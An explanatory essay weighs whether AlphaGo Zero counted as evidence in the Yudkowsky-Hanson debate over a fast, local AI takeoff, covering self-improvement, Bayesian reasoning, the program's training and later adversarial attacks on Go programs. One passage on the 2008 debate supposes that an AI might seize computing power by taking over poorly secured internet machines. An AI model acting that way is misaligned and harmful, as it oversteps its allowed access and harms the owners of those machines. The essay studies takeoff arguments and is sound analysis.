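# Whether AlphaGo Zero Was Evidence for or Against a Local AI Takeoff

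## The debate over local takeoff and how a Go program entered it

In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself (self-play), without studying human games, and after three days it played better than any person. That same month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was "an element of evidence" for his side of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson answered that one more narrow system, meaning an AI that does one task or a small family of tasks, is little evidence either way.

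Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system about as capable as people at nearly all economically important mental tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a local takeoff, one system or project outgrows the rest of the world combined. The alternative is growth spread across the economy, with many firms and AIs advancing more or less together. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a takeoff that is very fast and local.

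### What Yudkowsky and Hanson held

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the question in posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts to the blog debate. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the live debate and some later essays in more than 700 pages.

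On page 235 of that volume, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local increase in some AI's capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

The main engine of this growth was recursive self-improvement: an AI improves AI, and the improved AI then improves it further. People have always invented better tools and methods, but they have done it with brains that stayed much the same. An AI that can rewrite its own program improves the very thing that does the inventing. Yudkowsky's analogy, on pages 244 and 245, is a bond. If the owner spends each interest payment, the total return y grows in a straight line with time t, at some fixed rate m:

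y = m·t

If the owner puts each payment into more bonds, the rate of growth depends on how much has already piled up:

dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t) for a starting value of 1

A $100 bond at 10 percent earns $300 over thirty years in the first case and about $1,645 in the second. Yudkowsky used equations like these to make a qualitative point, that the future contains a feedback loop which past growth lacked. He did not think that solving them would describe a real self-improving AI (page 246). He also expected such a loop to be sensitive to small differences. In a nuclear pile, the reaction fades if each neutron produces 0.9994 new ones on average, and grows if it produces 1.0006. Self-improvement, he argued on page 259, should likewise either die out or accelerate out of control, and a smooth, gradual rise would require an unlikely balance.

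The argument so far is only about speed. To conclude that one system would outpace all others, Yudkowsky also needed a reason why the gains would stay where they arose, and he gave one on pages 278 to 281. The AI programs of 2008 had such different designs that none could directly use what another had learned. An improvement that one system made to its own code would be hard to sell to a system with different code, so the improvement and the further gains built on it would stay with the system that made it. He added that a slowly improving AI might also seize a great deal of computing power at once, for instance by taking over poorly secured machines on the internet (page 261).

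Hanson approached the question from the study of economic growth, where large gains usually come from many small innovations that spread between firms. On page 355 he distinguished architecture, the basic design and learning method of a mind or program, from content, the accumulated knowledge, skill and detail it holds. This distinction recurs in everything the two men later wrote about Go. Hanson suspected that AIs would improve mostly by gathering more and better content. If many developers shared content and kept to common standards, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others.

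Hanson also put rough numbers on the alternative. If a project found twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling its system's power, the system would become about a million times as powerful, which he thought "nowhere near enough". He reasoned on page 401 that the world holds about ten billion people, so a system able to take it over must be roughly ten billion times as capable as one person. Twenty doublings from one person's ability would fall short of that by a factor of about ten thousand.

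His historical test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, and he foresaw what they would look like earlier than almost anyone. Yet his team never became unusually productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed (page 10). Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak to count, because better tools did not do enough to improve the people who designed them. The example is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks that an AI rewriting itself resembles a team improving its software, which was much of what the two men disagreed about.

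Hanson also guessed that ems were more likely than hand-written AI to be the first human-level machines, and that they were two to six decades away (page 26). An em, or whole-brain emulation, is a scanned human brain that runs as software. In his scenario (pages 88 to 92), dozens of groups race to build ems, the leader is barely more than a year ahead, and sales begin once an em costs less than the wages of the person it copies. The economy then settles into a much faster rate of growth. Leads stay modest because information leaks. Hanson thought humans pulled so far ahead of other animals because human innovations could hardly spread to other species, whereas farming and industry spread to neighbours and so gave their pioneers far smaller leads.

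Shulman objected that even ems might produce a local takeoff. A project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies of them, all with the same aims. Such a group would hold together better than any cartel in history (page 93). Hanson doubted that the copies would stay so loyal, noting that twins fight and ideologues split into factions (page 95).

On pages 275 and 276, Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's view of AI as a collective foom, in which many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and grow together with their human owners and the economy around them. Yudkowsky warned there that he might be attacking a straw version of Hanson's view, but his summary agrees with what Hanson himself wrote on page 355.

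### Fast, local and soon

Both men expected world economic growth to accelerate. On page 354, Hanson wrote that history gives reason to watch for a transition, some time in the next century and lasting several years, to a world growth rate a hundred to a thousand times faster. On page 360, Yudkowsky described Hanson's forecast as an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years, which is about 190 times faster and so within Hanson's range. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the volume, also describes both men as expecting very quick growth once machine intelligence arrives, but differing over how localized it would be. Hanson called locality "the real sticking point".

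People who cite the debate often conflate whether takeoff will be fast, whether it will be local, and whether it will come soon, but the answers can vary separately. In Hanson's em economy, for example, takeoff is fast but shared rather than local. Yudkowsky allowed that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years (page 403), though he had earlier set a standard of weeks or hours. Hanson replied that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that this would still be a local foom, and that projects have kept secrets for two years before (page 408).

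They agreed in 2008 that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, but that progress up to then did not strongly suggest it would come in the next few decades (page 25). In his reply of October 2017, Hanson still wrote that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, but he accepted that an economy built on AI could grow faster than today's. As he recognized, a takeoff can come late and still be fast.

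Speed and locality are connected in one way, because faster growth makes a head start worth more. If capability doubles every sixteen years, a project six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 2 percent more capable. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. But the larger advantage favors a local takeoff only if the leader can keep its discoveries to itself for those six months, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about leaks and sharing.

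AlphaGo Zero's three days of learning bear mainly on the speed of a takeoff. A laboratory's large lead over its competitors bears on locality, and a result that arrives years before experts expected it bears on timing. Yudkowsky's 2017 post cited both how quickly Go programs had improved and how far DeepMind had pulled ahead. Only DeepMind's lead bears directly on his disagreement with Hanson, who had never denied that AI could improve quickly.

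### From AlphaGo to the review of 2023

Go entered the debate in March 2016, when AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Four exchanges followed over the next seven years.

- March 2016: Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, a Facebook post that he wrote during the match, argued that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else, as his local model would have it. Hanson replied that single firms often lead in single products, and that AGI would need a range of abilities more like a whole nation's. At issue was whether a lead in one game says anything about a lead in everything.
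- October 2017: Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero because it had thrown away centuries of human Go knowledge and played better for it. Hanson replied that broad abilities take complex combinations of many tools, and that this was one more tool. At issue was whether accumulated content really holds back rapid gains.
- 2022: Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, defended MIRI's old emphasis on self-improvement as a cautious argument that AI would far exceed people, and one that the Go programs had vindicated. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this in the thread below the post on the forum LessWrong. At issue was whether the old argument had set a minimum on what AI could do or had forecast how AI would in fact develop.
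- 2023: The review of the old predictions scored both men against fifteen years of events and put Hanson slightly ahead. At issue was whose general picture had left its holder less surprised.

Yudkowsky claimed that the Go result fitted his view better than it fitted Hanson's, a kind of claim that can be stated exactly using probability theory. He never claimed to have forecast the result. He wrote for MIRI that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

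### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another if it is more probable on the first than on the second. The measure of its strength is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the rival. Bayes' rule tells a person how far to move. In its odds form, for hypotheses A and B and an observation E, it reads:

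P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)]

In words, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

A baker wonders whether her oven's thermostat is broken. From past experience, she puts the chance at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a loaf burns. A broken thermostat would burn 60 percent of loaves and a working one 10 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 4, which is a 60 percent chance that the thermostat is broken.

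Suppose the loaf had instead risen to twice its usual height, which she has never seen and which happens to perhaps one loaf in a thousand. Height depends on the yeast, so such a loaf is just as rare with a broken thermostat as with a sound one. The loaf would astonish her, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds would stay at 1 to 4. Similarly, how strongly AlphaGo Zero counts for a local takeoff depends on how much more probable such a program is in a world headed for a local takeoff than in a world headed for a shared one, not on how much surprise it caused.

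On page 26 of the debate volume, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he judged that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent. Moving someone from 1 percent (odds of 1 to 99) to 10 percent (odds of 1 to 9) takes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 11, meaning one that is eleven times as probable if such a takeoff is coming as if it is not.

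## What AlphaGo Zero did and what it was given

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones that the opponent surrounds come off the board, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned the game. How the result bears on arguments about takeoff depends on what the program worked out for itself, what its designers supplied, and how much computing it used.

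### The learning loop

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a lookahead search. The network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in the current position and the seven before it, and outputs p, a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points, or passing), and v, a number from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player to move. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations and uses the network's output to choose which ones to explore further.

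DeepMind started the network with random weights, so the earliest games were random play. The program then repeated these steps:

1. Search the current position with 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the estimate of every move on the way there.
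2. Turn the search into a recommendation, π, which gives each move a probability according to how many simulations tried it.
3. Choose a move from π, and go on like this for both sides until the game ends. For each position, record the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
4. Adjust the weights so that p comes closer to π, and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, play the new network against the best one so far in 400 games. If it wins more than 55 percent of them, use it to generate the next self-play games.

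At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + k·P(a)·√N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average predicted result of the simulations that have gone through the move, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and k is a constant. At first the search favors moves that the network rates highly. As a move is tried more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mostly on Q(a). This shifts visits away from moves the network overrated and can shift them toward moves it underrated, so π usually favors much stronger moves than p does.

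The training step lowers a single number, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the error in predicting the winner. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player then lost, the error is 1.44. The sum over moves measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the search gives a move 70 percent and the network gave it 10 percent, that move adds about 1.61 to the loss, compared with about 0.25 if the network had also given it 70 percent. The last term, in which θ stands for the weights and c is 0.0001, penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance features of particular games.

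Better predictions from the network make the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better training targets. This resembles recursive self-improvement, but only the network's weights change. The learning rule, the search procedure and the network's layout stay as DeepMind wrote them. In MIRI's post, Yudkowsky cited the progress in Go as a sign that very rapid gains do not even require self-improvement.

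### Two training runs and two comparisons

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random weights.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Weight adjustments, each on 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Network size | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Result over 100 games | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

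AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training, while AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. AlphaGo Master, which came after AlphaGo Lee, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Master is the more informative opponent because it used the same network layout, learning method and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, Master at 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero at 5,185. Master therefore gained 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee while still relying on human games, and AlphaGo Zero gained another 327 without them.

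DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture only to imitate people, using amateur games from an online Go server. This network was stronger at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54.3 percent right against 49.0 percent for the self-taught network from the short run. But the self-taught network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, and it was beating the imitator within 24 hours of training. The imitator never trained against itself, so the comparison shows that self-play worked better than imitation alone, but not how much human games help a program that uses both, as Master did.

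A further test separated the effect of the network's layout from that of self-play. DeepMind trained four networks on the same two million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's layout with a residual network, in which each block of layers also passes its input straight on to the next, raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Lee had one network for choosing moves and another for predicting the winner, and merging the two added about 600 more. DeepMind had taken residual networks from published work on image recognition, so a large part of the improvement came from an idea that anyone could read about. (The paper calls this layout the "architecture", a narrower use of the word than Hanson's.)

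### The computing behind the three days

MIRI's post begins by noting that AlphaGo Zero "uses 4 TPUs", Google's specialized chips for neural networks. That figure is for playing a match, and by this measure the program did use less hardware than earlier versions. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs, and *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement (Silver and Hassabis 2017), lists 176 graphics processors for the first version of AlphaGo.

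Learning took far more hardware than playing matches. Adjusting the weights alone used 64 graphics processors and 19 servers. The *Nature* paper doesn't give the number of machines that played the self-play games, but it can be estimated from other figures in the paper. If a game lasts about 200 moves and each move takes 0.4 seconds, 4.9 million games amount to more than twelve years of continuous play. Fitting that into three days would take about 1,500 machines playing at once. With four TPUs each, as in the matches, that makes about 6,000 TPUs. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero, the program's successor, used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks, which suggests that the estimate is about right.

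So the three days are elapsed time on a very large installation. Repeating the short run by the same method on only the four-TPU machine from the post would have taken over a decade.

### What DeepMind built in

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge of Go that their program used, meaning whatever someone would have to replace before it could learn another game of the same type:

- The rules, including the legal moves and the scoring. These gave the search a perfect simulator, which computes exactly what position any sequence of moves leads to.
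- The geometry of the board. The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image, and its convolutional layers look for the same local patterns at every point.
- The symmetries of the game. A rotated or mirrored position is equivalent to the original, so each position yields eight training examples.

The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AlphaGo Zero was given a great deal, and that DeepMind was wrong to describe it as starting from a blank slate. He wrote cognition as a function f(a, r, k, e) of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing things, innate knowledge, and experience. For a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be minimal. AlphaGo Zero met none of these conditions. Most importantly, DeepMind's programmers wrote in tree search instead of having the program learn it. Nearly all Go programs had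 used tree search for the previous decade.

Marcus compared AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves. He guessed that the Atari system could not have mastered Go and concluded that AlphaGo Zero demonstrated "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

DeepMind's measurements support Marcus on tree search. When the fully trained network chose its moves without search, its rating fell from 5,185 to 3,055, slightly below the first AlphaGo of 2015. The network had also learned from search results. But search and convolution are general design, which Hanson calls architecture, and the rules of Go are very little content. Marcus's objection refutes the claim that the program started from nothing, but not Yudkowsky's claim that it did without the openings and tactics people had collected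 over centuries.

### How far the method spread

The method depends on several properties of Go. Both players see the whole position. The rules are fixed and involve no chance, so a program can simulate the result of any move exactly. Every game has a clear winner, so nobody has to judge how good the play was. Simulation is also fast, and a program can play millions of games without waiting for anything to happen in the outside world. Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to "zero-sum games of perfect information".

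Go also suits convolutional networks unusually well, because a local pattern means much the same wherever it appears on the board. Chess lacks this property, because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. In the LessWrong comments on MIRI's post, Zvi expected the method to work on chess with almost no changes. gjm doubted it, because fast calculation matters more in chess than subtle judgment of positions.

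Within two months of AlphaGo Zero's publication, Silver and colleagues applied a single algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with almost identical settings and a separate network for each game. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Against Elmo, a champion shogi program, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 without using the board's symmetries, so this built-in knowledge was not essential. It passed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two.

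In the chess match, AlphaZero's four TPUs had, by a rough count, about 5,000 times the processing power of the computer that ran Stockfish. gjm pointed this out and thought that Stockfish might have done about as well with that much hardware, so the match is poor evidence that AlphaZero's method uses computing power better than conventional chess software does. The result is good evidence that the method is general, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong.

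Two years later, DeepMind's *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns its own model of what follows from a move instead of being given a simulator. One function turns the observed position into a list of numbers, another predicts how a move changes those numbers, and a third uses them to estimate move probabilities and the game's result. The search runs entirely inside this model. MuZero still gets the list of legal moves in the actual position, and it still plays its training games under the real rules, which determine who wins.

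MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had written in January 2018 that DeepMind's Go programs could not learn the rules of a game, but MuZero later did so. He had also expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than systems for only one of them. This was partly true of MuZero, which was not given the rules but had an added component for learning them.

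MuZero was not given the rules, but it still needed extensive practice in an environment that a computer can run much faster than real time. In its main Atari test, it trained on 20 billion frames per game in 12 hours, which is over ten years of play at normal speed. Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a version that used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Its median score was 731 percent of a human tester's, compared with 2,041 percent for the main version.

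### Strange strategies that beat superhuman programs

The best Go programs remain well ahead of people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, was given a two-stone head start against KataGo, a leading open-source program, and won by two games to one. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

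KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did, and a program trained to exploit it has beaten it with no head start. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) describe this program in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained it solely against KataGo, by having it play game after game against a frozen copy, and used less than 14 percent of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It is a poor player in general, and amateurs beat it.

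The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones. KataGo does not detect the danger to the ring until the attacker can capture it on the next move. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. DeepMind's own programs are probably vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65 percent of games against a replica of AlphaZero that used a modest amount of search. AlphaGo Zero itself showed an early hint of uneven knowledge. It learned only late in its training to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human beginners learn.

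*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses, and newly trained attackers got past all of them. The figures below depend on how many positions the defending program searches per move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training, and this stopped the original attacker. A retrained attacker beat the version of December 2023 in 65 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move, and, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, in 27 percent at 65,536. Another attacker beat the strengthened version of May 2024 in 56 percent of games even at 65,536.
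- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defense. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing, then won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* adds that its success fell to 4 percent at 4,096. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better at high settings, and won 42 percent at 65,536.
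- They also trained a new program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that does not rely on convolution. It reached professional strength and was still vulnerable to ring attacks.

The repairs made attacks harder, especially against a program that searches deeply. But changing the network did not remove the vulnerability, which led Tseng and colleagues to suspect that self-play itself was the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never see the positions in which its habits fail. Even after training on many examples of the ring attack, the repaired programs lost to variants that a human novice can easily learn to stop.

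## Two different arguments: that early technology appears, and which technology comes first

Go programs far surpassed people while AGI was still some way off. Whether their early arrival favors Yudkowsky over Hanson depends on what each expected to see before AGI. Several people argued about this on LessWrong in June 2022, in the comments on Soares and Bensinger's post defending MIRI's old emphasis on recursive self-improvement.

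### The exchange of June 2022

Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, both then at MIRI, were answering critics who thought the institute had reasoned poorly about self-improving AI, because deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was making AI powerful without self-improvement. Around 2008, they wrote, most people either ignored AGI or assumed that it could not rise far above human ability, and MIRI used self-improvement to argue against that assumption. In their view, the important conclusion was that a sufficiently smart AI would leave people far behind, and self-improvement was one sound reason to believe it. The argument gave a minimum for how capable AI could become, which still held if AI surpassed people by some easier route. They therefore called it "a super conservative argument that has been vindicated in its conservatism", and dated the vindication to 2016, when they said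 AI went past "human culture". But the 2016 version of AlphaGo had been trained on human games, and the programs trained without them came in late 2017.

Christiano replied that Soares and Yudkowsky did not treat self-improvement only as a minimum. It seemed to him to shape their expectations and to be one of their reasons for doubting that safety research on today's kind of AI would help with later systems. Another reader of Soares and Bensinger's post supported this with earlier statements. Around 2006, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had announced on its website that it was seeking funds for a project "to create recursively self-improving AI". In the live debate of 2011, Yudkowsky had described a team working in a basement until its AI is smart enough to reprogram itself. Soares and Bensinger granted that such a "seed AI" was probably Yudkowsky's best guess before deep learning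 took off. Self-improvement was therefore also a forecast, which can fail even if the minimum holds.

Christiano also thought that the post misdescribed Hanson's position. He wrote that Hanson "seems to strongly agree" that recursive self-improvement will happen, but expects it to be slower and less local than Yudkowsky does. He cited *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about an economy of ems. As Christiano recalled, Hanson speculated there that within a few years of the first ems, more alien AI systems would be doubling their own productivity every few weeks. On this view, computers replace the brain's hardware before anyone replaces its software, and other astonishing things happen before AI redesigns itself, so an astonishing technology that arrives before self-improvement doesn't contradict Hanson.

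*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a similar forecast in which Hanson was less definite about which technology would come first. He expected a transition to an economy dominated by AI, perhaps as ems but perhaps in "more alien forms", and thought that a second transition, to even faster growth, might plausibly follow within a year or two. He also inferred from past trends that the coming transition would last roughly a decade.

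Soares answered that the order of events matters for judging between hypotheses. He thought the kinds of technology that had appeared so far counted against Hanson's view, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood that view. He also apologized for likely confusion, since he and Yudkowsky had perhaps not distinguished the threshold at which an AI can improve itself from others, such as the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees did not.

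Another commenter tried to clarify what Christiano had meant. In this reading, nobody doubted that the order matters, but critics can fault Hanson for underrating self-improvement only if they believe it will come before other transformative technologies, and Soares did not seem to hold that belief strongly. Critics could fairly attack Hanson's prediction that ems would arrive before AI that programmers build from scratch.

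Another reply, apparently Bensinger's, defended Yudkowsky's use of the Go programs. Yudkowsky had never argued that no impressive technology would come before AGI and that AGI would therefore bring a local foom. If he had, AlphaGo Zero would have counted against him, and it would have been bizarre of him to cite it. The reply listed what he did argue, which in paraphrase was:

1. Improving on the human brain is not hard.
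2. Relatively simple algorithms can do it, without a huge library of crucial components that someone must collect from all over the economy.
3. A mind can improve in important ways besides absorbing human culture faster or more accurately.
4. General intelligence is not just a set of different modules, each for one narrow domain, glued together.
5. If general intelligence does divide into modules, they work much better as one brain than as separate AIs scattered around the world.

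The reply claimed that AlphaGo and its successors were evidence for these premises, so far as board games can provide any.

### The argument from appearance and the argument from order

The participants were discussing two arguments that are easy to run together. One concerns whether impressive AI appears early at all:

- If Hanson is right, AI is unlikely to do anything astonishing before AGI.
- A Go program did something astonishing before AGI.
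- So the program is evidence against Hanson and for Yudkowsky.

The other concerns which of two technologies appears first:

- Yudkowsky expected technology A to come before technology B, and Hanson expected B to come before A.
- A came first.
- So the order is evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson.

The argument from appearance fails at its first premise. In 1997, eleven years before the blog debate, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, so both men already knew that a program could surpass people at a hard game long before anyone built AGI. Suppose each of them would have given an 80 percent chance, in 2008, that this would happen again in another game. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the arrival of a superhuman Go program would not change the odds between their theories. Details of the program, such as how simple it was or how little it relied on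 human knowledge, may still be evidence for one theory over the other.

Christiano applied the same rule to the future. He gave Soares a list of predictions for the next five years and said that if Soares agreed with all of them, Soares should not cite anything that happened in those years as evidence for his own view over Christiano's.

The argument from order can work, but only if both men's beliefs about the order are connected to their beliefs about local takeoff. The reply that listed Yudkowsky's premises made this point about ems. Suppose Hanson had believed that AGI would quickly lead to a local takeoff, but that ems would come first and change the world before that could happen. AGI arriving before ems would then have been strong evidence for a local takeoff, even on his own assumptions. But Hanson expected growth to be shared whether ems or other AIs came first. If he was wrong about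 ems, his technological forecasts deserve less trust, and he loses a few of his reasons for expecting small leads, such as the dozens of groups he imagined racing to scan brains. His main reasons, the importance of content and the ease of sharing it, do not depend on ems.

The table shows what each man's theory, as he argued it in 2008, made likely.

| Order of events | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Bearing on local takeoff |
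|---|---|---|---|
| Ems come before other human-level AI | Unlikely | Likely | Small |
| Capable AI comes before ems | Likely | Less likely | Small, since Hanson expected shared growth either way |
| AI takes over AI research early, while people still do most other work | Likely, within one project | Unlikely | Large, in favor of a local takeoff |
| AI takes over AI research late, alongside or after much other work | Unlikely | Likely, since an em could do almost any job | Large, in favor of shared growth |

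AI models already write programs and help with research, but nobody has yet run a human brain as software (an em), so Hanson was wrong about which would come first. He also predicted in the debate that AIs able to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, would be feasible "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learn from ordinary writing, so he was wrong there too. That mistake matters more to the dispute than the one about ems, because it concerns how much work people must do to give a machine knowledge.

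AlphaGo Zero does not settle any of the questions in the table. Hanson's prediction about ems concerned the first machines with roughly human-level general ability, and a Go program is no closer to that than Deep Blue was. The program also did no AI research, since it changed only its own weights. If it favors Yudkowsky, it is because it supports one or more of his premises.

### How much support passes through a premise

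Evidence for a premise is usually weaker evidence for the conclusion. Let Q be one of the premises, say that relatively simple algorithms can improve on the human brain, and let L be a local takeoff. The probability of L is an average over the cases where Q is true and where it is false:

P(L) = P(Q) × P(L given Q) + P(not Q) × P(L given not Q)

Suppose someone thinks that Q has a probability of 50 percent, and that a local takeoff has a probability of 40 percent if Q is true and 5 percent if it is false. For this person

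P(L) = 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 22.5 percent

AlphaGo Zero then comes out, and this person raises the probability of Q to 70 percent:

P(L) = 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 29.5 percent

A gain of 20 percentage points for the premise has become a gain of 7 points for the conclusion. In likelihood ratios, someone who moves this far is treating AlphaGo Zero as 2.3 times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false, but as only 1.4 times as probable if a local takeoff is coming as if it is not. Complete certainty about the premise would raise the probability of a local takeoff only to 40 percent. (The calculation assumes that AlphaGo Zero bears on local takeoff only through this one premise. If it supports several premises at once, the total gain may be larger.)

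The gain equals the change in the premise's probability multiplied by the difference the premise makes to the probability of a local takeoff, here 0.20 × 0.35. Yudkowsky and Hanson could agree about the 0.20 and still disagree about the 0.35. A simple algorithm is easier for rivals to copy than a vast collection of parts, so someone closer to Hanson's view might put the chance of a local takeoff at 10 percent if the premise is true and 5 percent if it is false. The same evidence would then raise that person's estimate from 7.5 to 8.5 percent. Arguing longer about Go would do little to resolve this disagreement, which is about how an AI project would relate to its competitors.

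AlphaGo Zero supports some of the five premises much more than others. It is good evidence that simple algorithms can outdo people, at least in a game with fixed rules and a perfect simulator, because one network and one search procedure were enough. It also shows that the best human players were far from the limit of what is possible in Go, which is some evidence that the human brain is easy to improve on. It supports the claim about human culture only to the extent that learning without human games shows that accumulated knowledge matters little.

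The two premises about general intelligence get much less support from it. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each of its three games, and none of these networks could play the other two. This is evidence that a method can be general, but it tells us hardly anything about whether one mind can be. The closest result in the Go research to modules working better together is that AlphaGo Lee's two networks played more strongly after DeepMind merged them. Both networks already belonged to a single program designed by one team, so the gain doesn't indicate how well separate AIs could cooperate through a market.

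The reply also restated the premises as a list of things that do not block a local foom. A ceiling on intelligence just above the human level, for example, would block one, and the Go programs are a small reason to doubt that such a ceiling exists. But ruling out obstacles shows only that a local takeoff could happen. All five premises could be true in a world where a dozen laboratories learn the same simple algorithm in the same year. Yudkowsky needed a further premise, that the gains would stay with the project that made them. Supporting it would require evidence that a single laboratory can get and keep a large lead.

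### When an unpredicted result favors a theory

Yudkowsky had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and he explained in 2017 that "reality held a more extreme position than I did". Soares and Bensinger repeated the remark in 2022 to show that his way of thinking had done well. This reasoning can be valid, although it sounds like an excuse because it counts a result that Yudkowsky bet against as a point in his favor.

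Imagine a scale that measures how quickly AI gains ability without improving itself. Hanson's best guess is 0, Yudkowsky's is 1, and the true value turns out to be 2. Suppose that each man's uncertainty forms a bell curve around his best guess, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor is

e^(−(2 − 1)²/2) / e^(−(2 − 0)²/2) = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5

Both men were wrong, but the result was about four and a half times as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Hanson's.

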